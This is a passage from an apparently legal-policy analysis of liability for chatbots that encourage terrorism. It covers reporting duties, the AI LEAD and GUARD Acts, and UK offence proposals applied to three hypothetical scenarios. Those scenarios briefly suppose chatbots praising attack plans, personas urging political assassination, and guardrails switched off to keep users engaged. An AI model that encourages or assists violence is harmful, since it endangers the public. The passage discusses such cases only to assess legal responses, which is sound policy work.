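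Hall might object in principle, because when Parliament required venues to prepare for terrorist attacks, he doubted whether the state could justify placing such duties on businesses and volunteers. The duty proposed for chatbots is easier to defend because it would apply only when the provider had seen evidence about a particular person, and the Digital Services Act already imposes something similar on hosts in the EU. The main drawback would be the loss of privacy for users, since people tell chatbots things they would not put in an email.

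In 2015, US Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr introduced a bill requiring internet companies to report terrorist activity they knew about. They modelled it on the duty to report child sexual abuse material, which does not require companies to search for such material. Critics said that terrorist activity was much harder to recognise than abuse material, and the bill did not pass. A later proposal, the See Something, Say Something Online Act, would have removed section 230 protection from services that failed to report suspicious posts about serious crimes. That penalty would give chatbot providers little reason to report, because section 230 probably does not protect their chatbots' replies.

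Congress would also have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. If Congress forced companies to search every conversation for threats, courts might treat the companies as government agents and exclude the evidence they found. A duty limited to what employees already know would avoid most of this problem.

### American bills on compensation and penalties

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A company that deployed someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue. Foreign developers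 would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

In the survivors' lawsuit against OpenAI, such a law would have settled whether ChatGPT is a product, but harder issues would have remained. The survivors would still have to prove that the design caused the shooting despite the attacker's own decision, and OpenAI could still invoke the First Amendment. The bill also creates no duty to warn the police. Like the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive, it would do little to help victims prove that a chatbot's reply led to an attack.

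Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a second bill, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It mainly aims to keep children away from AI companions, but its original text also contains an offence closer to terrorism law. A company could be fined up to $100,000 for making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages imminent physical violence. The imminence requirement is close to the one in *Brandenburg*, but *Brandenburg* also requires intention. If courts decide that chatbot replies are protected speech, they may strike down the recklessness part of the offence.

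Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### The three variants under each proposal

| Proposal | Variant 1: general-purpose chatbot | Variant 2: terrorist-leader persona | Variant 3: supporter's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's narrower terrorism version | Nobody | The creator, if he designed it to encourage terrorism | The supporter, if it produces propaganda |
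| Hall's hatred version | Nobody | The creator, only if he designed it to stir up hatred | The supporter, only if he designed it to stir up hatred |
| Kidron's terrorism offence | The company, unless it took reasonable steps | The platform, and probably the creator | The supporter, and perhaps the hosting site |
| Duty to report | The company, once staff read the plan | The platform, once staff read the plan | Nobody |
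| AI LEAD Act | The company, if a defect caused the attack | The platform or the model's developer, if a defect caused the attack | Possibly the supporter |

In variant 1, Hall's offences do not apply because the company designed its chatbot for lawful uses. Kidron's offence would apply as soon as the chatbot praised the plan or suggested how to carry it out, and the trial would be about the company's precautions. The company would have a good defence if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and this conversation was a rare failure, but probably none if it had switched off its guardrails to keep users talking. Of these proposals, only a reporting duty is aimed directly at stopping this man, but it depends on an employee having read his messages.

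Hall had in mind people like the creator of the persona in variant 2, where the attacker wants to kill a politician over a policy. If the persona encourages political assassination without expressing hatred of any racial or religious group, Hall's preferred offence does not cover it, but his narrower terrorism version does. A creator who meant the persona as a joke should not be guilty of either offence, because he did not design it to incite anyone. Under Kidron's wording, the joke would not matter. He would have to prove that he had taken reasonable steps and given users a way to report the persona's replies, and few people who make a chatbot for fun would have written a risk assessment.

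A tool offence would help prosecutors most in variant 3, where a supporter of the banned group trained a model on its propaganda and put it online. Prosecutors could rely on his training data and messages without finding anyone who had used the model. They already have good charges if the model teaches people to attack or if he built it to persuade them to kill. The new offence would matter if he only wanted the model to win sympathy for the group and spread its message, but the objection about free expression is also strongest in that case. The site that hosts the file could be guilty of making it available under Kidron's offence, which had no exemption for hosts. An offence modelled on the image-generator law would give the site a chance to remove the file first.
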